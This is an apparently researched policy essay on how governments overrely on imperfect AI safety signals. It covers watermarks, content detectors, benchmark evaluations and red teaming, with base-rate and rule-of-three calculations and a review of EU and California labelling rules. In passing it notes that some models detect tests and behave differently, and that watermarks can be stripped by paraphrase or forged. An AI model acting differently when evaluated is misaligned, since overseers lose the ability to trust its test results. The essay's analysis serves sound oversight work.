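# Policy overreliance on imperfect technical safety signals

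## What a technical safety signal can and cannot show

A technical safety signal is a measurable result, such as a watermark reading or a test score, that people take as evidence that an AI system is safe or a piece of content is authentic. Governments want to know whether a person or a machine made a text, image or recording, and whether an AI model is safe enough to release. Nobody can settle either question just by looking, so officials turn to signals. These signals provide real but partial information, and four kinds matter most for policy.

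A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a developer puts into AI output so that software can later recognize it. In text the pattern is a slight bias in word choice, in images a subtle variation across pixels, and in audio a faint change to the sound wave (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). Finding the pattern is good evidence that a generator that adds watermarks helped produce the content, but a missing watermark is only weak evidence that the content was made without AI, because the generator may never have added one or a user may have removed it. Provenance metadata, which is signed information in a file about the file's origin, has the same weakness.

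A detector is software that uses only the content, without a watermark, to estimate whether AI produced it. Text detectors look for statistical resemblance to AI writing, for instance in how predictable the words are to a language model, and have no information about how the text was written.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Many are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that evaluators put to every model and grade in the same way. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, points out that most such tests measure proxies. Evaluators cannot stage a biological attack to see whether a model helps with one, so they check whether it gives correct laboratory information, or whether people plan faster with it than without it.

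In red teaming, people or programs search for failures by trying to make a system misbehave. A red team can adapt its attacks to the system it is testing, which a fixed benchmark cannot do. But the results vary with the team's skills, tools and instructions.

Legislators, regulators, courts and public bodies all use these signals. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, collected 43 legislative documents on tracking and labeling AI content, mostly from the United States, from 2022 to the start of 2025. Seven were enacted laws. They note that public debate often calls metadata, labels and detectors all "watermarking", although these tools support different conclusions. According to Bengio and colleagues, governments and companies rely partly on evaluations when they make major decisions about releasing models. Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era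 writing from the final paper*, writes that a student can be accused on the basis of a detector score alone, and that the university can lose in court when it defends the score. This is an opinion piece by a former builder of plagiarism software, and it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

### When reliance becomes overreliance

Overreliance means giving a signal more weight in a decision than its evidential value supports. That definition is hard to apply directly, since people rarely agree on the exact weight a result deserves. Three tests are easier to check against the public record:

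1. An official statement claims more than anyone measured.
2. A decision rests on the signal alone.
3. The decision stands unchanged after a limit of the signal becomes known.

*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, offers a workable procedure for the claim test, which is to write down what someone claims and what the testers tested, then check whether the two match. The sole-basis test depends on how the signal is used. A decision rests solely on a detector's flag if the flag automatically fails the student, but not if a tutor reviews the essay first. The known-limits test requires dates, because a legislature that voted before researchers published a flaw is responsible only for how it acted afterward.

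A case that meets none of the three criteria is reasonable reliance on imperfect evidence. A case that meets at least one is overreliance, but some cases are more serious than others. A careful decision announced in a loosely worded press release probably does less damage than an automatic decision, even if the automatic one is announced in careful terms.

Ignoring a useful signal because it is imperfect is also an error. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments: acting on thin evidence can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to harm. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, accepts most of the recent criticism of safety benchmarks but rejects the conclusion that they are close to worthless. She argues that anyone can calculate which claims a result supports from the number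 of trials and the rate of harm, and that existing tests support quite strong claims about common harms.

### False alarms, misses and base rates

A false positive occurs when a test flags a case that lacks the property it is meant to detect, and a false negative occurs when the test misses a case that has it. Vendors and researchers usually report both as rates. Officials need to know how likely a flagged case is to have the property, which also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that have it.

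Take a detector that catches 99% of AI-written texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, and run it on 10,000 texts.

| Base rate of AI texts | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Share of flags that are right | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 198 of 200 | 98 of 9,800 | 67% | 2 |
| 20% | 1,980 of 2,000 | 80 of 8,000 | 96% | 20 |

Both rows describe the same detector. At a base rate of 2%, it raises 296 flags, of which 198 are correct, so one in three flagged writers is innocent. At a base rate of 20%, one in 26 is innocent. In general, the share of flags that are correct is πT / (πT + (1 − π)F), where π is the base rate, T is the true positive rate and F is the false positive rate.

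A flag from this detector multiplies the odds that a text is AI-written by T/F, which is 99, whatever the population. Starting odds of 2 to 98 become about 2 to 1, and starting odds of 20 to 80 become about 25 to 1. The flag is strong evidence in both settings, but odds of 2 to 1 are far from enough to convict anybody. They would be adequate for choosing which texts to examine more closely.

Flags from less accurate tools are much less reliable when the thing they look for is rare. Schnell's *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the example of a detector with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate. About 16% of its flags are correct at a base rate of 1%, compared with 95% at a base rate of 50%. For images, *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) calculates that when 1% of images are synthetic, about 48% of flags are correct from a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate.

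Real tools can also produce mostly false alarms when what they look for is rare. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared a combination of AI-image detectors with a single detector. The combination had 9.4 times the false positive rate, so at a base rate of 1% only about 13% of its alerts would be right, compared with 57% for the single detector. *HALLMARK* (2026) measured how well language models check citations and found that at a base rate of 2%, roughly 24 of every 25 entries flagged by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 would be false alarms.

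The 1% false positive rate in the table may be too high for the best current text detectors. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low rates for two of them on essays from before ChatGPT. But even low rates add up when one person is tested repeatedly. At 1% per essay, an applicant who submits four honest essays has nearly a 4% chance of at least one flag, if the errors are independent.

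Officials who set policy seldom know the base rate. Nobody has a reliable count of the AI-written essays in a particular school, and the number changes as habits change. It is more honest to report the share of flags that would be correct at each of several plausible base rates than to report a single accuracy number.

### What a clean result leaves open

Evaluations and red teaming raise a different problem, because officials most want them to find nothing wrong. Although one reproducible failure proves that a system can fail in a given way, a thousand passes cannot rule that failure out, because the next input may trigger it. Bengio and colleagues likewise caution that risks are not necessarily low just because a red team identifies none.

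A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate, and medicine has a standard way to calculate it. Suppose each use of a system fails with probability p. If the uses are independent, the chance of n in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives very nearly 3/n. Under this "rule of three", no failures in n independent, representative trials gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, a test of this size would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

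Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out the rule in their 1983 paper "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* later recommended it to surgeons, who tended to call a technique safe because they had seen no complications. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug safety specialists apply it under regulatory requirements when a trial shows no case of a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds two questions that apply unchanged to AI: how thorough were the methods for detecting harm, and how many cases did the investigators follow, for how long?

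The bound matters because AI systems run at large scale. If evaluators run 3,000 independent and representative trials of a chatbot and see no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1%. With ten million public uses a day, up to 10,000 failures a day would still be consistent with that result. Expected failures are the rate times the number of uses, a conversion that *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also applies to its own results. To lower the bound to ten failures a day, the evaluators would need three million trials without a failure.

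Ten thousand is an upper bound, and the true number could be zero. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that people who, out of caution, use the upper bound as an estimate in further calculations can end up with worse decisions. They recommend using whatever else is known about the risk. For an AI model, that might include the record of its predecessors. It is also possible to estimate the chance of kinds of failure that testing has not yet found, as Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) do in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*.

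Actual AI benchmarks are smaller than the example. By Kaur's calculation, a run with no failures on AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful requests, gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would complete the benchmark without failing 59% of the time, and one that fails once in 10,000 would do so 95% of the time.

Kaur also shows that a failure outweighs a clean result when the question is whether a system can fail at all, but not always when the question is how often it fails. In the second case, the answer depends on how common the harm is. She compares pairs of hypotheses in which one harm rate is double the other, on a 520-prompt test. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of nearly 14, because about five failures should have appeared at 1%. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%,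 a clean run shifts the odds by about 3%, while one failure nearly doubles them in the other direction. A clean run and a failure carry equal weight at a harm rate of roughly 0.13%. Clean benchmarks therefore provide substantial evidence about common harms but almost none about very rare ones. Most AI companies' safety frameworks address dangers such as biological weapons, where harm may well be that rare, though nobody has measured the rate.

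The assumptions behind all of this fail against an attacker, because the rule of three treats inputs as random draws from ordinary use, while an attacker searches for an input that makes the system fail. Once attackers find one, they can reuse it and share it. A weakness that ordinary users would hit once in ten million attempts can then work nearly 100% of the time for the people who most want to exploit it.

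The testers' probes are not independent either. An expert who sends a hundred probes, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial by Kaur's count, and one clean trial leaves an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate. A skilled campaign can still be strong evidence, but only if there is reason to think the same team would have broken an unsafe model and failed against a safe one.

### Four ways a signal misleads

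The most familiar problem is measurement error, where the instrument gives the wrong reading for the item being tested, as with a false positive or a false negative. In tests of AI models, the error often comes from how failure is defined. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* counted failures in three ways: harmful answers alone, harmful answers plus answers where the model should have refused, and both of these plus gibberish. Google's Gemma produced almost no gibberish but had a non-refusal rate of 14.14%, so its failure rate depends heavily on which count the tester uses. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that work, measures a system's safety at all.

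A safety test can measure every response accurately and still mislead if its items differ from the inputs the system will receive in use. Kaur compared two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This is weaker evidence against the benchmarks than it may seem, because they are meant to resemble attacks rather than ordinary traffic, and no large public collection of real attacks exists for comparison. Still, without some argument linking a test to real use, passing it doesn't show that failures in real use will be rare.

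Near-duplicate test items cause a related problem. If the 3,000 trials in the earlier example came in families of 25 paraphrases, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, they would provide about as much information as 880 independent trials. The upper bound would rise from 10,000 failures a day to roughly 34,000.

Once a test result has consequences, people and models adapt to the test. Developers tune models to do well on a benchmark, or its questions leak into the training data, and scores rise without a matching gain in ability, as CSET warns. Writers paraphrase AI text until detection software no longer flags it. Some models now detect that they are being tested and behave differently, which is called evaluation awareness. A test that was perfectly representative when designed can lose its value this way, and official reliance speeds up the loss by raising the stakes.

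Finally, a claim can go beyond what a test measures even when every number is correct. Stanford HAI gives the example of GPQA, a respected benchmark of science questions. A high score shows that a model answers such questions well, but companies have cited it as proof of general reasoning ability. This mistake is easier to miss with detectors. A reader who sees "98% AI-generated" will probably take it as a 98% chance that AI wrote the text, but Schnell lists several other things the number might be, including a model score rescaled to look like a probability, a percentile, or the share of sentences that look machine-made. The reverse mistake occurs when a detector finds no trace of manipulation in an image and someone declares the image authentic. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* notes that the image may come from a generator the detector was not trained on.

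## Watermarks and content labels

A watermark avoids the problem of unfamiliar generators, because the company that runs the generator adds the pattern that its own software later looks for. But watermarking works only on content from companies that add a watermark and give other people a way to read it.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A watermark biases the draw. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, explain the method behind SynthID-Text, the system with which Google marks the text of its Gemini chatbot. Reduced to a single round, it has four steps:

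1. The company keeps a secret key. Before each draw, its software combines the key with the preceding few tokens (usually four in SynthID-Text) to produce a number that looks random to anyone without the key.
2. From that number, the software gives every candidate token a score of 0 or 1, as if by tossing a coin for each.
3. The software draws two candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score. Another coin toss settles ties.
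4. To read the mark later, somebody with the key recomputes the score of each token in the text and takes the average.

Text without the mark averages about 0.5 because its author chose the words without regard to the scores. Marked text averages more. When the two candidates are different tokens, the winner scores 1 with probability 3/4, since it scores 0 only if both candidates do. When they are the same token, that probability is 1/2. If C is the probability of drawing the same token twice, the expected score is therefore 1/2 + (1 − C)/4.

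The signal is stronger when the next word is less predictable. If two words are equally likely, C is 0.5 and the expected score is 0.625. If one word has a 99% probability, C is about 0.98 and the expected score is 0.505, which is very hard to tell from chance. Detection therefore takes many tokens, and more for a list of capital cities than for a short story. SynthID-Text runs several rounds for each token, so its expected scores are harder to calculate, but Google's researchers also found the watermark easier to detect in longer and less predictable texts. They also compared about 20 million live Gemini responses and found no statistically significant drop in user feedback, so the watermark seems to make responses little or no worse for readers.

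A positive reading shows that one particular company's model probably produced much of the wording, but it doesn't show how much the person contributed. Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) gives the example of an analyst who spends a week on research and argument, then asks a model to make the English sound natural. The model may choose every word of the final version. The watermark would look the same if the model had also done the research and thinking.

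Provenance metadata, unlike a watermark, is a record attached to a file. The software that makes the file attaches the record, which can include the name of the AI system and the time of creation, and signs it with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has altered the record or the content. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group.

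Checking a record's signature doesn't rely on a statistical estimate, so it has nothing like a watermark's error rate, and the record can hold far more detail. But the record is attached to the file, not embedded in the words or pixels as a watermark is. A screenshot of an image doesn't include the record, and text in a chat message has no file to attach one to. For text that people copy from place to place, a watermark is usually the only mark available.

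### Removal and forgery

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved in 2024 that no text watermark can be "strong", meaning that nobody can remove it without making the text worse. Their proof assumes an attacker who can tell whether a text is still good and can make changes that tend to leave it good. As Delbianco and colleagues explain, the theorem rules out a general guarantee against that attacker, but it does not show that current watermarks are worthless. It does not establish how much effort removal takes in practice, how many people would bother, or how well a mark survives honest users' edits. Other researchers have built marks with proven resistance to particular kinds of edits.

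A law can't sensibly require a watermark that is impossible to remove, because no one can make one. It could reasonably require a watermark that survives ordinary use, though someone would then have to define ordinary use.

Rewording a text can remove its watermark even without a determined attacker. In *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) generated five texts with an open-source version of SynthID-Text and had another model paraphrase and summarize each one. The detector recognized four of the five originals and none of the ten reworded versions. The test was tiny. By the calculation behind the rule of three, zero out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate as high as 26%, and the ten versions are not independent, since they come from five texts. The four recognized originals also barely cleared the detector's threshold of 0.52, with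 scores between 0.520 and 0.527, so longer texts might well have done better. Still, a paraphrase replaces most of the word choices that hold the watermark, so a larger test is unlikely to point the other way.

Forgery is the opposite problem, in which someone puts a false mark on a human text or another company's output. It is probably the worse danger for a person under suspicion, because a positive reading is the evidence people have most reason to trust. Nemecek and colleagues warn that open detection tools could help forgers, but report no measurements of this effect. The risk gives companies a reason to keep their detectors closed, which makes it harder for outsiders to check them.

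### How much text a verdict needs

Much watermarked text will be edited, though most of it will probably never be attacked. Delbianco and colleagues calculated how much light editing weakens the signal. Each score depends on one token and the h tokens before it. If an editor who does not know the key replaces a share d of the tokens at random, a score keeps its bias only when all h + 1 of those tokens are unchanged, which happens with probability (1 − d)^(h+1). With d = 0.10 and h = 4, this is 0.9^5, or 0.59, so replacing one token in ten removes about 41% of the signal.

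When 59% of the scores survive, the detector needs nearly three times as much text. It cannot distinguish the surviving scores from the spoiled ones, so it averages them all together, and the length of text it needs grows with the inverse square of the signal. A company that calculated its mark's tolerance from the intact scores alone would set it too high. In one simulated case, with texts of 4,000 tokens, it would certify that the mark tolerates the replacement of 36% of tokens, when the true limit is about 20%.

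Delbianco and colleagues also propose a rule for judging from a score whether a text is marked. Before releasing a detector, the company scores texts it knows to be marked and texts it knows to be unmarked, both similar to those the detector will be used on. It then compares each new score with both sets of scores. In the simulation, a score is too high for unmarked text if it falls in the top 1% of the unmarked set, and too low for marked text if it falls in the bottom 10% of the marked set. The first limit is stricter because false attribution is the more serious error.

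| Compared with unmarked texts | Compared with marked texts | Verdict | How to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | Ordinary | Supported | The evidence favors this company's watermark |
| Ordinary | Too low | Not supported | The text may still come from another model, or have lost its mark |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | Inconclusive | Too little evidence to tell |
| Too high | Too low | Inconclusive | The score fits neither group, which may mean that the system has changed |

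With 10% of tokens replaced, the simulated detector returned "supported" for only 23.9% of marked texts at a length of 200 tokens. About two-thirds came back as inconclusive, and most of the rest as "not supported". In the more favorable of the two kinds of simulated text, the average bias is 0.095 per token, so an unedited marked text of 200 tokens should score about 2.7 standard deviations above chance. Editing lowers this to 1.6, which is below the threshold of about 2.3 for "supported". By the same calculation, the detector should confirm only about 64% of marked texts even without editing.

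At 3,200 tokens the figure was 89.9%. This is about the maximum under these settings, because the rule, by design, misses the lowest-scoring tenth of marked texts.

The share of correct verdicts also depends on the base rate. If 2% of the texts examined carry the watermark and the detector wrongly returns "supported" for 1% of the rest, only about a third of the "supported" verdicts at 200 tokens would be correct.

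These numbers do not describe Gemini or any other product. Delbianco and colleagues simulated one round per token, whereas SynthID-Text uses several, and their editor replaces tokens at random, which is not how people revise. The general lesson that short, edited texts give weak evidence still seems safe, because it follows from how the watermark works. It also seems safe to warn against calibrating a detector on unedited text when it will be used on edited text. When the researchers edited 15% of the tokens but compared the results with scores from unedited text, the detector wrongly returned "not supported" for 80% to 99.8% of marked texts, instead of the intended 10%. A company could easily make this mistake by calibrating its detector on unedited output and then releasing it to the public.

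### From voluntary pledges to a legal duty

Watermarking entered American policy in 2023, when seven leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House that explicitly mentioned it, and eight more joined later, as Nemecek and colleagues recount. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 also cited watermarking, but President Trump rescinded the order in 2025, and the United States has no federal requirement to mark AI content. The European Union and California have adopted binding rules.

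| Date | Step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI companies make commitments to the White House | Voluntary |
| August 1, 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force | Binding, but Article 50 applies only two years later |
| June 10, 2026 | The European Commission publishes the final Code of Practice | Voluntary |
| July 8, 2026 | EU legislators adopt an amendment that gives older systems more time | Binding |
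| July 20, 2026 | The Commission publishes guidelines on Article 50 | Official interpretation, not binding |
| August 2, 2026 | Article 50 and California's AI Transparency Act begin to apply | Binding |
| December 2, 2026 | The extra time for older systems runs out | Binding |

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. Companies that fail to comply can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

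The feasibility qualification gives companies limited leeway. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), feasibility is an objective standard. A company cannot use a lack of staff or money as an excuse for not adopting a method that others use, and it has to update its methods as the field advances. But it does not have to deploy a technique that is still experimental or does not yet exist. Read this way, the law requires good current practice and does not conflict with the impossibility theorem.

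The guidelines also exempt companies from marking computer code, grammar corrections and AI translations of existing text. So even if every company complied perfectly, a missing mark would not rule out that a model chose every word of a text.

Six independent experts wrote the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the practical detail. They start by conceding that in most cases no single technique meets all four of the Act's requirements. Companies that sign must therefore normally use both signed metadata and a watermark for audio, images, video, and text inside files such as PDFs. Free-form text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is enough, and signatories can omit it for texts of up to 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words). Signatories must also provide a detection tool, in most cases free of charge, and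 by February 2, 2027 they must make their watermark detectors work with one another's.

The drafters accept that a watermark may be less reliable in texts not far above 200 tokens. They also let companies reserve text detectors for verified experts, because the tools may give "misleading or low-confidence results". This restriction is supposed to end once better detectors exist, but Delbianco and colleagues point out that it gives a company with a poor text detector more control over who may use it, and so less reason to improve it. The drafters considered forensic detectors, which need no planted mark, too immature to meet the Act's requirements.

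In 2025, Nemecek and colleagues criticized lawmakers for setting no quantitative thresholds for robustness, and the Code does not set any either. Signatories measure their own error rates, and until recognized benchmarks exist they may use internal ones, subject to review by the authorities. According to Creatives Unite's *The EU is drafting rules to identify AI-generated content*, an early draft called for detection tools to return confidence scores, but the final Code does not require them. Because people easily misread percentages, leaving out the scores may do little harm, but companies should at least have to offer an "inconclusive" result, which the Code does not require.

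Signing the Code is voluntary. Following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, and does not create the legal presumption of conformity that companies gain by following a formal EU harmonized standard. Signing still has substantial practical benefits. The Commission judged the Code adequate on July 8, and under its guidelines regulators will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and may treat doing so as a mitigating factor when they set a fine. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance by other means, for example by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information. About 190 organizations had signed by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026). Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

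*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Anthropic explained in August how it would mark text from its model Claude. According to CEPA, Anthropic and Google now watermark text, while OpenAI is testing the technique.

The July amendment gave systems already on the market before August 2 until December 2 to comply with the marking duty. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that a separate ban took effect the same day on AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, with fines of up to 7% of turnover. The ban does not depend on marks. The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) that EU bodies were still writing common technical standards for marking and detailed rules for interoperable detection. It described Poland's AI office, which opened on October 28, as the first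 fully established national enforcement body. No regulator appears to have announced a fine for unmarked content in the first days after December 2.

California's AI Transparency Act covers AI providers that have at least a million monthly users and whose products are accessible in the state. They must offer a public detection tool and embed disclosures of origin in images, video and audio. These disclosures must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. The act leaves out text, the medium in which marks are weakest. China requires both visible and hidden labels on text as well as on images, video and audio. Readers can see a visible label without a detector, although in text it is easy to delete.

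### Audits of labels and detection tools

A mark informs the public only if somebody reads it and shows the result. In May 2024, LinkedIn's head of digital safety promised an experience in which "everyone can accurately identify AI-generated images and video." In October 2025, the online publication Indicator ran its first audit of how often platforms label such content. It published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labeled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%.

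For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labeled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only platform that had not improved since October.

The tests used easy cases, files from large companies that take part in the labeling effort, to see whether labels would appear. A person who wants to deceive can choose a generator that adds no marks, so the results provide little evidence about how well watermarks resist attack. They measure the whole process from generating a file to displaying it, which failed at several points. Meta did not seem to be attaching C2PA metadata to images from its own meta.ai tool, although it sits on the coalition's steering committee. Whether a label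 appeared also depended on the device used to upload the file. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind C2PA, had acknowledged after the first audit that many platforms read the metadata but sometimes use it only internally.

The audit makes it possible to estimate how much a viewer can learn from a missing label. Suppose 20% of the images in a feed are AI-made and the platform never labels a genuine photograph by mistake. At Instagram's labeling rate, an unlabeled image still has about an 18% chance of being AI-made, so the viewer learns almost nothing from the missing label. At LinkedIn's rate, the chance falls to about 8%, which is a real improvement but not a guarantee that the image is genuine. Both figures are optimistic because they assume that all the AI images come from generators like those in the audit.

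David Evan Harris, who helped write California's act, told Indicator that the March results confirm that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". He has an obvious stake in binding rules, but at least for Instagram, the results are hard to interpret any other way.

In August 2026, after the new laws had begun to apply, Indicator and the human rights organization WITNESS ran 243 tests of public detection tools. They chose thirteen companies that met California's user threshold, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney and ElevenLabs. They found no dedicated public tool for seven of the companies. Only one of the other six had a tool that recognized every image from the company's own generator.

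Indicator describes the seven missing tools as an apparent breach of current law. That seems right for California, where the duty applied immediately, but it is less clear for the EU, where generators already on the market had until December 2. Repeating the audit now would test the European rules more fairly and show whether the companies were late or simply not complying.

### Where officials claim too much

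The legal texts themselves largely pass the claim test. Article 50(2) and California's act both limit their requirements to what is feasible, and the Code states that text detection can mislead. These texts give readers no reason to believe that a detector can prove who wrote a paragraph.

The Commission's publicity makes less careful claims. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling of AI-generated content* (2026) announced that the requirements "help people recognise when content has been generated or altered by AI" and reduce the risk of deception. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) repeated the claim in July as a prediction. Nobody had measured either effect, and Indicator's two audits had by then shown that platforms failed to pass on a large share of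 existing marks and labels. Strictly speaking, both statements fail the claim test. The failure is mild because a binding duty may well work better than the voluntary system Indicator examined, and no decision depends on the wording of a press release.

In its guidelines, which regulators will use, the European Commission describes the aim of marking as enabling people to distinguish AI content from other content, such as content made by humans. A mark can identify AI content from companies that use one, but the absence of a mark does not show that a human made the content, because some AI content, such as short texts, exempt translations and edited passages, carries no readable mark.

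The EU rules do well on the sole-basis test. The duty falls on companies, and writers and artists face no penalty based on a watermark reading. The guidelines tell those who judge whether content is illegal to disregard marks and labels. A regulator checking a company can look beyond the company's own test results and demand access to its tools.

The danger is that other users of the same detectors will rely on them too much. Signatories must give verified experts, including educational institutions, access to a text detector even when they withhold it from the general public. A university could then treat a positive result on a 250-token answer as proof of cheating, which the evidence is too weak to support. CEPA warns that employers and publishers could make similar mistakes, but it doesn't document a case. The overreliance would be the university's or the employer's, but the EU could make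 it less likely by requiring detectors to include an "inconclusive" result and to state the length of text they need.

The record on the known-limits test is mixed. The drafters of the Code did respond to technical limits. The law firm Freshfields notes that the final version added the 200-token threshold and the exception for free-form text. Delbianco and colleagues published their simulation in October, so the drafters could not have taken it into account in June. The AI Office has promised to review the Code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* web page, and the first review will be the time to judge how the Code treats short texts.

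The lack of a duty on platforms is harder to excuse. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, platforms that merely distribute other people's content do not have to preserve or display marks, and the guidelines only encourage them to. The Commission could not have created such a duty through guidelines, and the largest platforms do have to address systemic risks under the Digital Services Act, where marks may help them. But legislators could have added a duty when they amended the AI Act in July 2026, and they did not add one, even though Indicator had shown in October 2025 and again in March 2026 that marks often fail to reach viewers as labels. This is the clearest instance of overreliance in the EU's marking policy, and it concerns whether viewers see the marks as labels more than the watermark itself.

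## Detectors of AI-generated content

People can run a detector without help from the company whose model produced the content, even on text that never had a watermark or lost it in editing. But the detector relies only on the style of the text, with no secret key to check, and a person and a model can write in the same style.

### How text detectors work

One approach measures how predictable the wording is. The software uses a language model to calculate the probability p of each token given the tokens before it. The perplexity of a text of n tokens is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). If half the tokens had a probability of 1/2 and the other half 1/8, the perplexity is 4. Language models tend to produce likely words, so low perplexity suggests AI text. Some detectors also measure "burstiness", which is how much the predictability varies across the text, because people tend to mix plain and surprising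 sentences more than models do.

The other approach is a trained classifier. Developers train a neural network on texts of known origin until its scores separate the human texts from the AI ones. They then choose a threshold above which the software labels a text "AI". A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but more missed AI texts. Developers can also train the network further on human texts it wrongly flagged, a technique called hard-negative mining.

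Both approaches work better on longer texts, since a few odd word choices can dominate a paragraph but tend to average out over several pages. Genre matters because some human writing is very predictable, such as laboratory reports, which follow fixed conventions, so a scientist and a model may write nearly the same sentences. The generating model matters because a classifier is trained on text from particular models, and a new model may write differently. Perplexity has a similar weakness, since the detector usually measures it with a different model from the one that wrote the text.

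### The early record

OpenAI released a free classifier in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reported that it caught 26% of the AI-written texts in a deliberately difficult English test set and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. A flag therefore multiplied the odds that a text was AI-written by only about three, compared with 99 for the hypothetical detector in the first section. OpenAI called the tool very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, recommended it only for English, and warned against using it as a primary basis for decisions. It withdrew the classifier on July 20, 2023, because of its low accuracy.

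Other detectors of the time were also poor. The computer scientist Debora Weber-Wulff and her colleagues tested 12 public tools. Even the best were less than 80% accurate at identifying AI text, according to Scientific American's *Tech Companies’ New Favorite Solution for the AI Content Crisis Isn’t Enough*. Lightly editing the text made all of them much less accurate.

Liang and colleagues found in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) that detectors wrongly flagged essays by non-native writers far more often than essays by native speakers. Much of this gap is probably due to the detectors' use of perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. People with a smaller English vocabulary use more common words, which are easier to predict, so detectors are more likely to mistake their writing for AI output.

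### What current text detectors can do

The best text detectors no longer fit the digital rights group EFF's earlier description of such tools as "so inaccurate as to be dangerous". In 2026, the research organization Epoch AI tested the versions of three commercial detectors available in June. Pangram is a trained classifier that does not use perplexity, GPTZero relies on perplexity and burstiness, and Originality.ai is a classifier trained on a large labeled collection.

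The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all from before 2022. For the AI texts, Epoch used Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each author, each model read five passages and wrote a new piece in the same style. It then wrote another on the same topic from a plain prompt such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". This gave 297 AI passages of each kind.

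| Result | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 (4%) |
| Plainly prompted AI passages missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 (1%) | 1 of 297 (0.3%) |
| Style imitations missed | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |
| Imitations of fiction missed | 1 of 99 | 2 of 99 | 5 of 99 |
| Imitations of scientific writing missed | 25 of 99 | 24 of 99 | 29 of 99 |

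Both false positives and misses varied widely by genre. Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were fiction, while all three products missed about a quarter of the scientific imitations or slightly more. The effect of the generating model varied by product. Pangram missed 20% of Gemini's imitations and 5% of GPT-5.5's, whereas Originality.ai missed 14% of Gemini's and 27% of GPT-5.5's. Epoch counted "mixed" verdicts as misses. Counting them as detections would lower Pangram's miss rate from 10% to 6% and GPTZero's from 11% to 9%.

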